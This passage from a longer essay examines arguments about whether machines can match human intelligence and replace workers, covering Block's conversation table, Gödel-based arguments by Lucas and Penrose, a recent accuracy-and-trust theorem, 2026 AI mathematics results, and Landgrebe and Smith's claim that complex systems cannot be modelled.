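You can estimate how long the table would be. Zheng and Meister put the rate at which people take in information from English text at 28 to 45 bits a second, so 50 is generous. At that rate, an eight-hour day of 28,800 seconds contains 1.44 million bits. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so there are 2<sup>1,440,000</sup> possible days of input, or about 10<sup>433,000</sup>.

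The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if you could write one row on each atom, you would have only enough for a little over five seconds of the accountant's reading. Zheng and Meister find that people act on only about 10 bits a second, but even at that rate there are about 10<sup>86,700</sup> possible days. They estimate that the senses collect about a billion bits a second, and a table covering all of that would need 10 to the power of nearly 9 trillion rows. All these numbers are finite, so the table is logically possible, but it is physically impossible to build in our universe.

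The argument proves less than it seems to, even about logical possibility. By the same reasoning, there is a finite table showing whether each program of up to 1,000 characters will ever halt. That table wouldn't solve the halting problem, which covers programs of every length, and nobody knows how to fill in even this finite table. Similarly, the accountant's table exists mathematically, but to write it, someone would first have to know what a good accountant would do in every situation.

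### Block's talking machine

Block used a table of this kind to attack the view that anything able to converse sensibly is intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which at least one of them always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. It then does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

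Philosophers disagree about what the example proves. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of how it uses language, not because of its inner processes. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the table as using memory to avoid nearly all reasoning, and dismisses such programs as irrelevant to the philosophy of mind. As with Searle's room, the dispute would not matter to a client who got good answers.

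Block considers the objection that his machine would be too big. By one estimate, there are 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical 20-word English sentences. If only 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, a conversation of 100 such sentences could go in 10<sup>1500</sup> different ways. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what "intelligence" means. That is a good reply for his purpose, but a machine that replaces a firm's accountant must also be physically possible.

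Block also suggests that the machine might be physically possible. If matter is infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, all the tapes might fit into the space of a human head, perhaps with creatures the size of electrons doing the recording. A more practical suggestion is that the programmers could use Basic English, which has 850 words, store the shared openings of conversations only once, and add tricks like those in Weizenbaum's ELIZA. The machine needn't be perfect, since people also get bored and misread questions. Still, Block accepts that these measures only postpone the explosion in size. For a long enough conversation, making the machine any bigger might cause it to collapse into a black hole.

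Another objection is that the table works only up to a fixed time limit. Block points out that people have a time limit too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years. People also do their jobs for a limited time, since an accountant, for example, eventually retires.

### Why cost becomes the question

Aaronson uses a table of replies to argue against Penrose, who claims that computers can't do something that human mathematicians can. Aaronson supposes that two people never need to exchange more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one decides that the other is conscious. This limit is very generous but finite, so the table could pass Turing's test. He concludes that if anything fundamental stops computers from passing, it isn't uncomputability.

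Penrose had already accepted that a computer might by chance produce the right mathematical statements without understanding them, but he said the odds against it were enormous and that his real concern was how anyone decides which statements are true. Aaronson objects that Penrose has given up looking for a task that people can do and computers can't, and that uncomputability is irrelevant if we have to look inside the computer to see whether it understands.

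According to Aaronson, Penrose could have said that the table works but takes up too much space. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If they grow with the square, for example, doubling the problem's size quadruples the resources needed. The accountant's table grows exponentially, which is much faster. At 50 bits a second, every extra second of reading multiplies the number of rows by about a thousand trillion.

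Gödel had noticed the importance of computing time in 1956, in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof in a given formal system. But a program can decide whether the statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols, by checking every string up to that length. Even with only two symbols, there would be about 2<sup>1000</sup> strings, and a computer could not check them all before the universe ran out of usable energy. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find out quickly whether such a proof exists, it could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

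An opponent of AI could therefore claim that every program able to pass for a human needs exponentially growing resources, and so cannot be much better than the giant table. Aaronson finds no compelling evidence for this claim and sees little hope of proving it, even if it is true. When he wrote, mathematicians had been unable to prove even the much more definite claim that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check (the P versus NP problem).

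The brain is evidence against the claim. It does an accountant's work with about 10<sup>11</sup> nerve cells and 10<sup>14</sup> connections, and it fits inside a skull. If a computer can simulate those cells with a practical amount of computation, it doesn't need a giant table. Block notes that a program simulating a person step by step might run for a year with the same equipment it needs for an hour, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Each extra hour adds the same amount of work, whereas the table grows exponentially. An opponent would have to argue that the brain does something that is computable but impractical to simulate.

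Aaronson points out that all experience suggests the problems computer scientists call intractable are at least as hard for people as for computers, so they don't support the idea of a logical barrier to machines replacing humans. Computers are better than people at finding the prime factors of an enormous number, for example. Any human advantage would have to lie outside the general difficulty of these problems. People might be faster at special cases of them that contain a pattern, or uniquely good at something unrelated, such as writing poetry.

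Aaronson says that anyone relying on human pattern-spotting must explain what the patterns are and why no efficient program could ever find them. For example, a person can see at once that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. In 2011, standard programs for solving logical puzzles would have tried one arrangement after another, taking an exponential number of steps. But a program that counted the pigeons first would also find the answer.

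### Finding the program

Neither the simulation argument nor the table shows that anyone can find a usable program. The table would be useless even if somebody wrote it. The simulation argument makes it plausible that a smaller program exists, but doesn't provide one. In *Rigorous academic arguments on whether AIs can replace all human workers?*, a commenter similarly says that you could in principle build a computer out of hydraulic valves, but shouldn't expect to play a modern video game on it soon.

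Another commenter there argues that people need only a finite number of tasks done to live reasonably well, so anyone who says machines can't do them all should name an exception. This is a fair challenge to someone who claims to have found a barrier, but a sceptic's failure to name an exception doesn't give anyone a program for every task.

In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He doubted that programmers would succeed in writing such a system directly. He took machine learning and artificial evolution more seriously, because in both, people set up a process that searches for the program. Such a process doesn't have to copy a brain. To automate an accountant's job,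 it could search for any program that produces good accounts from the accountant's documents, however that program works.

Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that even if an efficient program for passing Turing's test exists, finding it might take exponential resources. In that case, a computer could run a human-like mind with modest resources, but people might never be able to write the program.

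## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds surpass machines

A big enough table of replies could match everything a person types in a working life, but some philosophers think mathematics proves that no machine could match everything a mind is *able* to do. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Thirty years later the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that people can see that such statements are true and machines can't. If he was right, there is a logical barrier to machines matching minds, though perhaps a very narrow one.

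### The two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it can prove or disprove every statement in its language. Gödel showed that arithmetic, unlike Euclidean geometry, has no complete set of axioms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states the first theorem as the claim that any consistent formal system that can do some arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. The arithmetic required is little more than adding and multiplying whole numbers. Both theorems also require that a person could check whether something is a proof in the system by following rules.

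Gödel found a way for a system about numbers to express statements about its own proofs. Call the system S.

1. Give every formula a number, as a library gives every book a shelf mark. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number too.
2. Checking a proof is a matter of following rules, so in terms of these numbers it is a calculation. S can therefore express "number p is a proof of formula number n".
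3. Write a formula with a blank in it: "Take formula number \_\_ and put that same number into its blank. S has no proof of the result."
4. This formula has a number as well, say 5,000. Put 5,000 into its blank and call the result G. G is about what you get by putting 5,000 into the blank of formula 5,000, and that is G itself.

So G is true exactly when S has no proof of G. Suppose S had a proof of G. That proof could be checked by a calculation within S, so S would also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. S would then be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

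Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency to show that S cannot disprove G either. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, as the philosopher Peter Koellner explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018).

The second theorem follows because most of this reasoning can be formalized in S. In *Gödel’s theorems*, Detlefsen (1998) describes the main step, a proof in S that if S is consistent, then G. If S could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G. But S cannot prove G if it is consistent, so a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency.

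### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts and works by definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that the sentence is true.
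4. A machine that fully modelled the mind would be able to produce every truth that the mind can.

He concludes that no machine fully models the mind. In his view, adding a random element to the machine makes no difference, because that element could only select among steps that the rules already allow.

An obvious reply is to add G to the machine's axioms, but this produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas considers a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever. He points out that it must do so by some finite rule, which a mathematician can use to construct another Gödel sentence. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist names a machine and Lucas names something it can't do.

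Turing had anticipated part of this, writing that a person who catches out one machine has won only a "petty triumph", since no one could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas answers that he is trying to show only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better. For that purpose, it is enough that the machine fails on one question, even a "rather niggling, even trivial" one.

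### Whether we know that we are consistent

Critics attack the third premise most. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, G is true, and a machine running S can prove this conditional itself. To go further than the machine, a person has to know that S is consistent. She may have good reason to believe this about a system in a textbook. But S here represents all of her own mathematical reasoning, so she has to know that her reasoning could never lead to a contradiction.

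Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems. In standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove everything, including G.

Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He argued that we drop a contradiction when we notice it and don't assert just anything, whereas an inconsistent system can prove any statement. He later added that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* answers that we might have to assume we are consistent and still be wrong. A contradiction might also lie so deep in our beliefs that nobody has drawn anything absurd from it.

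Lucas admits that the common-sense theory of sets turned out to be inconsistent, and says that we would always repair such a fault once we found it. We probably would, but we can be ready to repair contradictions without knowing that none are left, and an engineer could build the same readiness into a machine.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing's own answer, in a 1947 lecture, was that the theorems limit only machines that never make mistakes. They leave open how intelligent a machine could be if it sometimes got things wrong, as people do.

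The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine of this kind, which would adopt unproved statements as provisional axioms and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that the machine might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence, which would be false but would never lead to a contradiction. If its makers gave it rules for choosing better, he said, someone could construct a Gödel sentence for those rules. In general, he thought a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

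He seems to be wrong about this. A program can examine searches that may never end, such as a search for a proof of G in S. It first answers "this search will never succeed" for every search, then runs them all a little at a time and changes its answer whenever one succeeds. Many of its first answers are wrong, but it changes each answer at most once, and each is eventually right. That includes its answer about the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem applies to systems that never retract anything, and this program's final answers are not the theorems of any such system.

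But nobody can tell by looking at the program on a given day which of its answers are final. Mathematicians face a milder form of the same difficulty. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood didn't find the mistake in it until 1890.

### Which machine you are

Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty in 1967. To construct a system's Gödel sentence, you need to know the system's rules in detail. If a formal system captures everything a person can prove, it may be as complicated as her brain, and she may never be able to write it down or understand it. She could then be a machine that can't find its own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help her. They might write the sentence out, but she would still have to know that the system was consistent to tell that the sentence was true.

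Studying the brain doesn't help much either. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a person who learned from a brain scan which system she was would be using information from outside that system. Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove with its own resources, so it doesn't stop a machine from learning about itself from a scanner too.

Critics also question what it means to "see" that G is true. Someone who sees it is using an extra premise, that S is consistent. A second machine with the axioms of S plus this premise could prove G in a few lines, so the ability is not especially human. Lucas can reply that the second machine has its own Gödel sentence, which a person can also see is true. David Lewis objected that Lucas had given no reason to think he could do this for every sentence in the endless series produced by repeating this step. Lucas answered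 that he needs only one sentence for each machine. That is true, but one of those machines is the one that supposedly represents Lucas himself, and he has shown only that people can see the truth of Gödel sentences for systems they already understand and trust.

In *Minds, Machines and Godel*, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley (1962) called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and applied it to Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it without difficulty. Yet nobody would conclude that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind than his readers, or that he is human and they aren't.

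The comparison is imperfect because G is an ordinary, if enormous, statement about whole numbers, whereas Whiteley's sentence is close to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Still, it shows that when a speaker can't assert something that everybody else can see is true, the reason may be the speaker's position rather than a lack of intelligence.

### Penrose's second argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It avoids Benacerraf's difficulty because nobody has to inspect a system to see whether it is reliable. It uses the idea of a sound system, which is one that proves only truths. In Chalmers's summary, slightly simplified, it goes like this:

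1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. In short, I am F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. If I add the true statement "I am F" to F, I get a larger system, F′, which is also sound.
3. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I worked it out using only my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F, and F′ contains both.
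6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers thinks this argument avoids the obvious faults of the earlier ones. He places the problem in step 2's claim that I *know* my reasoning is sound. He argues that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the thinker is a machine.

Chalmers's proof uses a sentence that means "I do not believe this sentence." Suppose I know that my beliefs are consistent, and that I can reason about them. If I believed the sentence, I would also believe that I believed it. But the sentence means that I don't, so my beliefs would contradict each other. I know that they don't, so I conclude that I don't believe the sentence. That is what the sentence means, so I now believe it, and I have contradicted myself. This reasoning doesn't assume that I am a computer, so an immaterial soul that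 was certain of its own consistency would contradict itself too. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound, but that we cannot know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose (1996) replied in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* that a thinker can trust itself without contradiction if it makes claims only about a narrow class of statements. He chose P-sentences, which are statements that a particular computation will never end. "I do not believe this sentence" is not generally a P-sentence, so a thinker that answers only questions about computations never has to assert it. Penrose imagines an oracle that gives the right answer about every P-sentence. It can privately believe in its own soundness without contradiction, but it isn't a computer.

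This does answer Chalmers's proof as he gave it. But Penrose still has to persuade us that people know their methods are sound, and don't merely trust them. He argues that the purpose of a mathematical proof is to produce belief, and that doubting mathematics as a whole would undermine science too. However, a mathematician can trust arithmetic completely in practice without claiming that no discovery could ever make them doubt it. Penrose also regards errors like Kempe's as unimportant, because mathematicians can correct them and he is interested in the ideal they are trying to reach. Focusing on that ideal makes his argument harder to refute, but also less applicable to actual mathematicians.

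Penrose's argument also goes beyond P-sentences, because "I am F" and "F is sound" are not statements about a single computation. Later logicians tried to write out all the steps exactly. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner found that the argument needs notions of truth and proof that can apply to statements about truth and proof, which is where paradoxes tend to arise. He built a consistent system with such notions and found that the argument is invalid in it. In *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* (2018), Stern reports that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. Stern did find a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but it relies on a feature that Stern calls pathological.

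### Gödel's either-or

Gödel claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he said his results show that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve by any method. His examples concern whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

An ideal human mathematician, with unlimited time and no mistakes, could prove a certain set of statements. If no machine could produce exactly those statements, the first alternative holds. If some machine could, they are the theorems of a formal system, and that system has a Gödel sentence, which is true but can't be proved in the system. The ideal mathematician therefore can't prove the sentence either, and she can't prove its negation, because the negation is false. So whether the sentence is true is a problem that no human could ever solve.

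Gödel believed that the first alternative was true and the second false, but he didn't think he could prove it. He hoped that a proof would come once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about notions that apply to themselves. He also thought that both alternatives counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, he reasoned, it can't be just the brain, which seems to be a finite machine. If we can never solve some problems, mathematics can't be merely our own creation, since a creator would know everything about what he had made. Neither inference is secure. The brain might be a physical system that does something no Turing machine can, and people can invent the rules of chess without knowing how a perfectly played game would end.

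Koellner examined whether Gödel's either-or is a "mathematically established fact", as Gödel called it. He wrote down principles for proof in a particular system, proof by an ideal human, and truth, and from these he proved the either-or. But earlier results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson imply that the first alternative cannot be derived from the same principles, even though those principles seem to include everything that Lucas and his allies assume. Koellner also built a stronger system for Penrose's argument and showed that neither alternative can be proved or refuted in it.

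Gödel's theorems don't settle whether even an ideal mathematician surpasses every machine, though someone could still discover a convincing new principle that does. Koellner also stresses that the question is narrow, since it concerns only the mathematics that an ideal mind could produce and leaves out creativity, moral judgement and falling in love. He adds that he is sceptical of the terms of the debate.

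### What would follow for work

Even if Lucas were right, a machine that did a mathematician's job would have only one weakness: it could never produce its own Gödel sentence as true. Mathematicians aren't hired to do that for machines, and if a department ever needed it, a second machine could supply the proof.

Lucas accepts that engineers could build a machine to imitate any particular piece of mental behaviour, and denies only that one machine could imitate every piece. He says these claims are consistent, just as there is a number greater than any you choose but no number greater than all the others. In 1983 the philosopher David Boyer objected that a person's total output is finite, so a machine could store it. Lucas answered that he was concerned with everything a living person *could* do, not with what she ends up doing. That may be the right question for a theory of the mind, but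 employers pay for what people end up doing, which is a finite list of things.

Lucas also allows that a sufficiently complicated artefact might get Gödel questions right, but he says it would then have a mind and no longer count as a machine. On his view, people might one day create minds out of "valves and relays" as well as by having children. An artificial mathematician of that kind could take a human's job whether or not we called it a machine.

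A simulated mathematician may also not be the kind of machine Lucas describes. Searle argued against Penrose that a program simulating a mathematician's brain need not contain a formal version of mathematics. Its rules would be about nerve cells, and its output would include good proofs, bad proofs and remarks unrelated to mathematics. Chalmers notes that some system of axioms and rules would still yield the statements the simulated mathematician finally accepts, along with whatever follows from them. But those rules might be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by looking at them whether they were sound.

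Penrose's view would matter more for work, because he thinks mathematicians use a non-computational understanding all the time, not just on Gödel sentences. If so, digital computers ought to do badly at ordinary research mathematics. He also doubts that evolution or AI developers could produce an algorithm that matches human mathematical insight, since our remote ancestors had no use for advanced logic. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity to understand, which later turned out to be useful for mathematics. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the general capacity is non-computational.

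### A theorem about accurate and trusted systems

A recent theorem brings Gödel's reasoning closer to the systems that companies sell. According to Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them strictly:

- An *accurate* system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
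- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

In the simplest version of their proof, the system, A, has to determine whether programs will stop. Someone writes a program that runs A to check whether the program itself will stop. If A's answer is yes, the program runs forever. If A gives any other answer, the program stops at once.

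If A is accurate, it can't predict either outcome, because the program would make the prediction false. So A answers "don't know", and the program stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops, but A can never give that answer. They can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A lacks human-level reasoning.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, to systems that answer partly at random, and to checking whether a program ever does something harmful. One version asks whether a program will stop within a fixed number of steps, which is computable because a computer could run the program and see. They show that for some programs, an accurate system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost that many steps, while people who trust the system can settle the question with a short proof. Another version requires only that the system's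 stated probabilities be within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, there is a program that stops with at least 99 per cent probability but on which the system always abstains.

Gödel's theorem seems correct, but it gives humans no special advantage. Suppose an auditor, Maria, never gives a wrong answer, and her colleagues all trust her. One of them writes a program that asks Maria whether it will stop, runs forever if she says yes, and stops otherwise. Maria can't truthfully say yes, so the program stops, and her colleagues can prove it. By the standard the argument applies to machines, Maria lacks human-level reasoning. Her colleagues have the advantage because the program doesn't depend on their answers, and another AI system could be in the same position.

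The definitions are also much stricter than any employer's, and no accountant would meet either one. A system counts as inaccurate if it gives one wrong answer in a billion, and it lacks human-level reasoning if it leaves a single puzzle unsolved. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior. They suggest that programs which consult the system about themselves may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. A firm that used an AI system to approve software would then have some reason to be careful with software that calls the same system, and could have a different system or a person check it.

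### Machine mathematics in 2026

AI results in ordinary mathematics have improved quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

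The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the collection in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 had 43 problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI, 2026). But the corrections can't explain most of the rise from 5 to almost 98 per cent.

Research problems, unlike benchmark problems, don't have known answers. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reports that they include results connected with the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, two central subjects in mathematics. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof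 could contain errors. Outsiders can't run the model to see how often it fails, and mathematicians have had almost no time to read the manuscripts or judge how many matter.

None of this refutes Lucas. He expected machines to outdo people in nearly every respect, and a machine that has proved 722 theorems, or any other number, could still be unable to prove a particular one. If Lean is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove, but mathematicians have translated a large amount of their work into it without running into that limit. Most of what they want to prove seems to lie well within what existing systems can prove.

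The results are harder to fit with the idea that ordinary mathematics needs something non-computational. Penrose could say that the programs don't understand what they prove, and he may be right. But a program doesn't solve almost every problem in a difficult collection by luck, so if it lacks understanding, solving those problems doesn't require understanding.

The remaining questions about mathematicians' jobs are practical. Mathematicians also decide which problems are worth solving, teach students, and tell engineers when they have asked the wrong question, none of which a benchmark tests. In the short run, the 722 manuscripts may even create work, since people will want to know which of the unchecked ones are right and how the others might be useful.

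## The claim that complex systems cannot be modelled

Lucas and Penrose looked for one thing that a mathematician can do and a machine can't. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the much broader claim that nobody can describe human intelligence in mathematics well enough for a computer to reproduce it. They kept this argument in the second edition (2025) and defended it against critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026).

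### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. A computer can match that intelligence only if it runs an adequate mathematical model of the system.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith conclude that AGI is impossible. Their definition of AGI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), covers any AI that is at least as intelligent as humans, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as humans do. They argue that a faster computer would not help, because nobody could give it the right program.

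"Complex" has a technical meaning here. A clock is what Landgrebe and Smith call a logic system, because people can predict its behaviour from equations. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features that they think put a system out of reach of such equations:

- Its parts change over time, and new kinds of parts appear.
- Its parts affect one another in different ways, as the proteins in a cell do.
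- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it at once.
- It is non-ergodic, so averages over its possible states do not predict its path.
- An outside source of energy keeps it from settling down, as the Sun does with the weather.
- Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

Living things have all seven. The strongest evidence that they are hard to model may come from a roundworm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells. Researchers have mapped every connection between these cells but still could not model the worm's behaviour, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2023.

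But a system can be predictable even if its equations are difficult. No general formula gives the paths of three bodies that attract one another, but Simon notes that NASA's approximations were good enough to steer a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres wide and 7 million miles away. NASA still can't predict whether it will rain on a particular street a month from now, and Simon accepts for the sake of argument that some systems can't be modelled adequately.

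The book also contains a shorter argument that a computer is a logic system, so whatever runs on it is a process in a logic system and cannot model a complex system. Simon replies that this confuses a model with the thing it models. A weather program can represent a disorderly storm even though it runs on an orderly machine. Simple rules can also produce behaviour that is hard to predict. In the Game of Life, squares on a grid turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on, and often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it.

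### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

The formal part of the case depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, for a given quantity, if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. If you roll a die 6,000 times, your average will be close to 3.5, and so will the average of 6,000 people who each roll once. You can therefore learn the crowd's average by watching one person for long enough. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, or the average along a single history never settles on a value.

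Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a game, a player's wealth is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But in a long game, almost every player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This is equivalent to losing about 5 per cent a round, because √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

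Suppose everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds. The average over all possible outcomes is about £13,150, but a player who wins 50 times and loses 50 times ends up with 52p. About 86 per cent of players lose money, while a few very lucky ones win enough to pull up the average. Someone who knew only the average would mistake the game for a good investment.

This example shows that an average can mislead, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model. The two multipliers and a fair coin are a complete model of the game, and we needed nothing else to work out these figures. A program could learn the rule by watching a few dozen rounds. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people can analyse this game, but say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems because those lack recurring patterns. In that case, the obstacle is the lack of patterns, and showing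 that a process is non-ergodic does not show that it lacks recurring patterns.

### From past data to later use

Machine learning finds patterns in past examples. Suppose a firm trains a program on 10,000 old invoices. Its training error is the average penalty for its mistakes on them:

training error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x<sub>1</sub>), y<sub>1</sub>) + … + ℓ(f(x<sub>n</sub>), y<sub>n</sub>)]

Here n is 10,000, f(x) is the program's reading of invoice x, y is the correct reading, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. The firm cares about the error on next year's invoices. Statistical learning theory lets it estimate that error from old invoices if both sets come from the same probability distribution, meaning that each kind of invoice is as likely to turn up next year as it was before.

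Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails for human intelligence. People and their surroundings keep producing situations that were not in the training data, such as a new tax or a new type of fraud. A low training error then does not guarantee good performance later.

They are right that there is no guarantee, and firms that ignore this can lose money. But the program may still succeed. It may have learned something that also applies to the new cases, and somebody can show it the new tax law, which is how human accountants learn about new taxes. A non-ergodic process can also still meet the condition. In Peters's game, the mix of wins and losses stays the same in every round, even though wealth is non-ergodic.

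Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to theorems from 1989, which show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as you like. Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorems but point out that they don't show whether training will find the right network. The theorems also assume a fixed function and a fixed range of inputs, while the world keeps changing. This is a good reply. A network, like the table of everything an accountant might do, can exist mathematically without anyone being able to produce it.

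### Why they reject the simulation argument

Defenders of AGI can answer with the simulation argument, supported by Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they agree that the brain is a physical system, but in their 2026 paper they reject the argument for three reasons.

They first say, correctly, that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They add that modern physics doesn't support it, because physicists have good models of only a small part of nature, mostly in artificial or idealised settings.

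Their second reason is that a simulation needs data nobody can get. To simulate a brain exactly, you would need its starting state and its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how its quantum state changes. A brain contains roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. An instrument that measured a billion particles a second would take about three billion years to measure them all, and the brain would have changed by then.

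This is a strong objection to copying a specific brain particle by particle, but few people who want to automate accounting plan to do that. A much less detailed model might be enough, and training produces useful programs without measuring anyone's brain.

Their third reason is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict what happens in the open world. That is true, but the brain's owner can't predict what happens there either. If a simulated accountant were as surprised by next year's tax changes as the real one, and coped with them equally well, it could do her job.

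### What kind of impossibility is left

In the first edition, Landgrebe and Smith said a solution "cannot be found" for "a priori reasons of mathematics", as Astral Codex Ten quotes them. That sounds like a logical impossibility, like the halting problem. In 2026 they write that they do not claim a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once somebody knows its equations and starting state. They also say a system can be simulable in principle despite the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models".

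This concession gives up the claim that a program matching human intelligence would contradict a theorem. Such a program may exist, and a computer may be able to run it. The remaining claim is that nobody will ever find such a program.

William Rapaport had already argued that this was the most they could show. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), which later appeared in a symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, he separates two meanings of "cannot". The "epistemic cannot" means that we do not currently know how to model complex systems, and the "logical cannot" means that no method of modelling them is possible. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version but support it with evidence for the epistemic one. They review existing kinds of mathematics and find none adequate, but they do not prove that no other kind could be, or derive a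 contradiction like the one that shows no program can solve the halting problem.

They consider the possibility of new mathematics. Rapaport reports that they think it would have to go further than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and that they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. He replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. The two physicists' pessimism is some evidence that the mathematics is hard to find, but it doesn't prove that no such mathematics exists.

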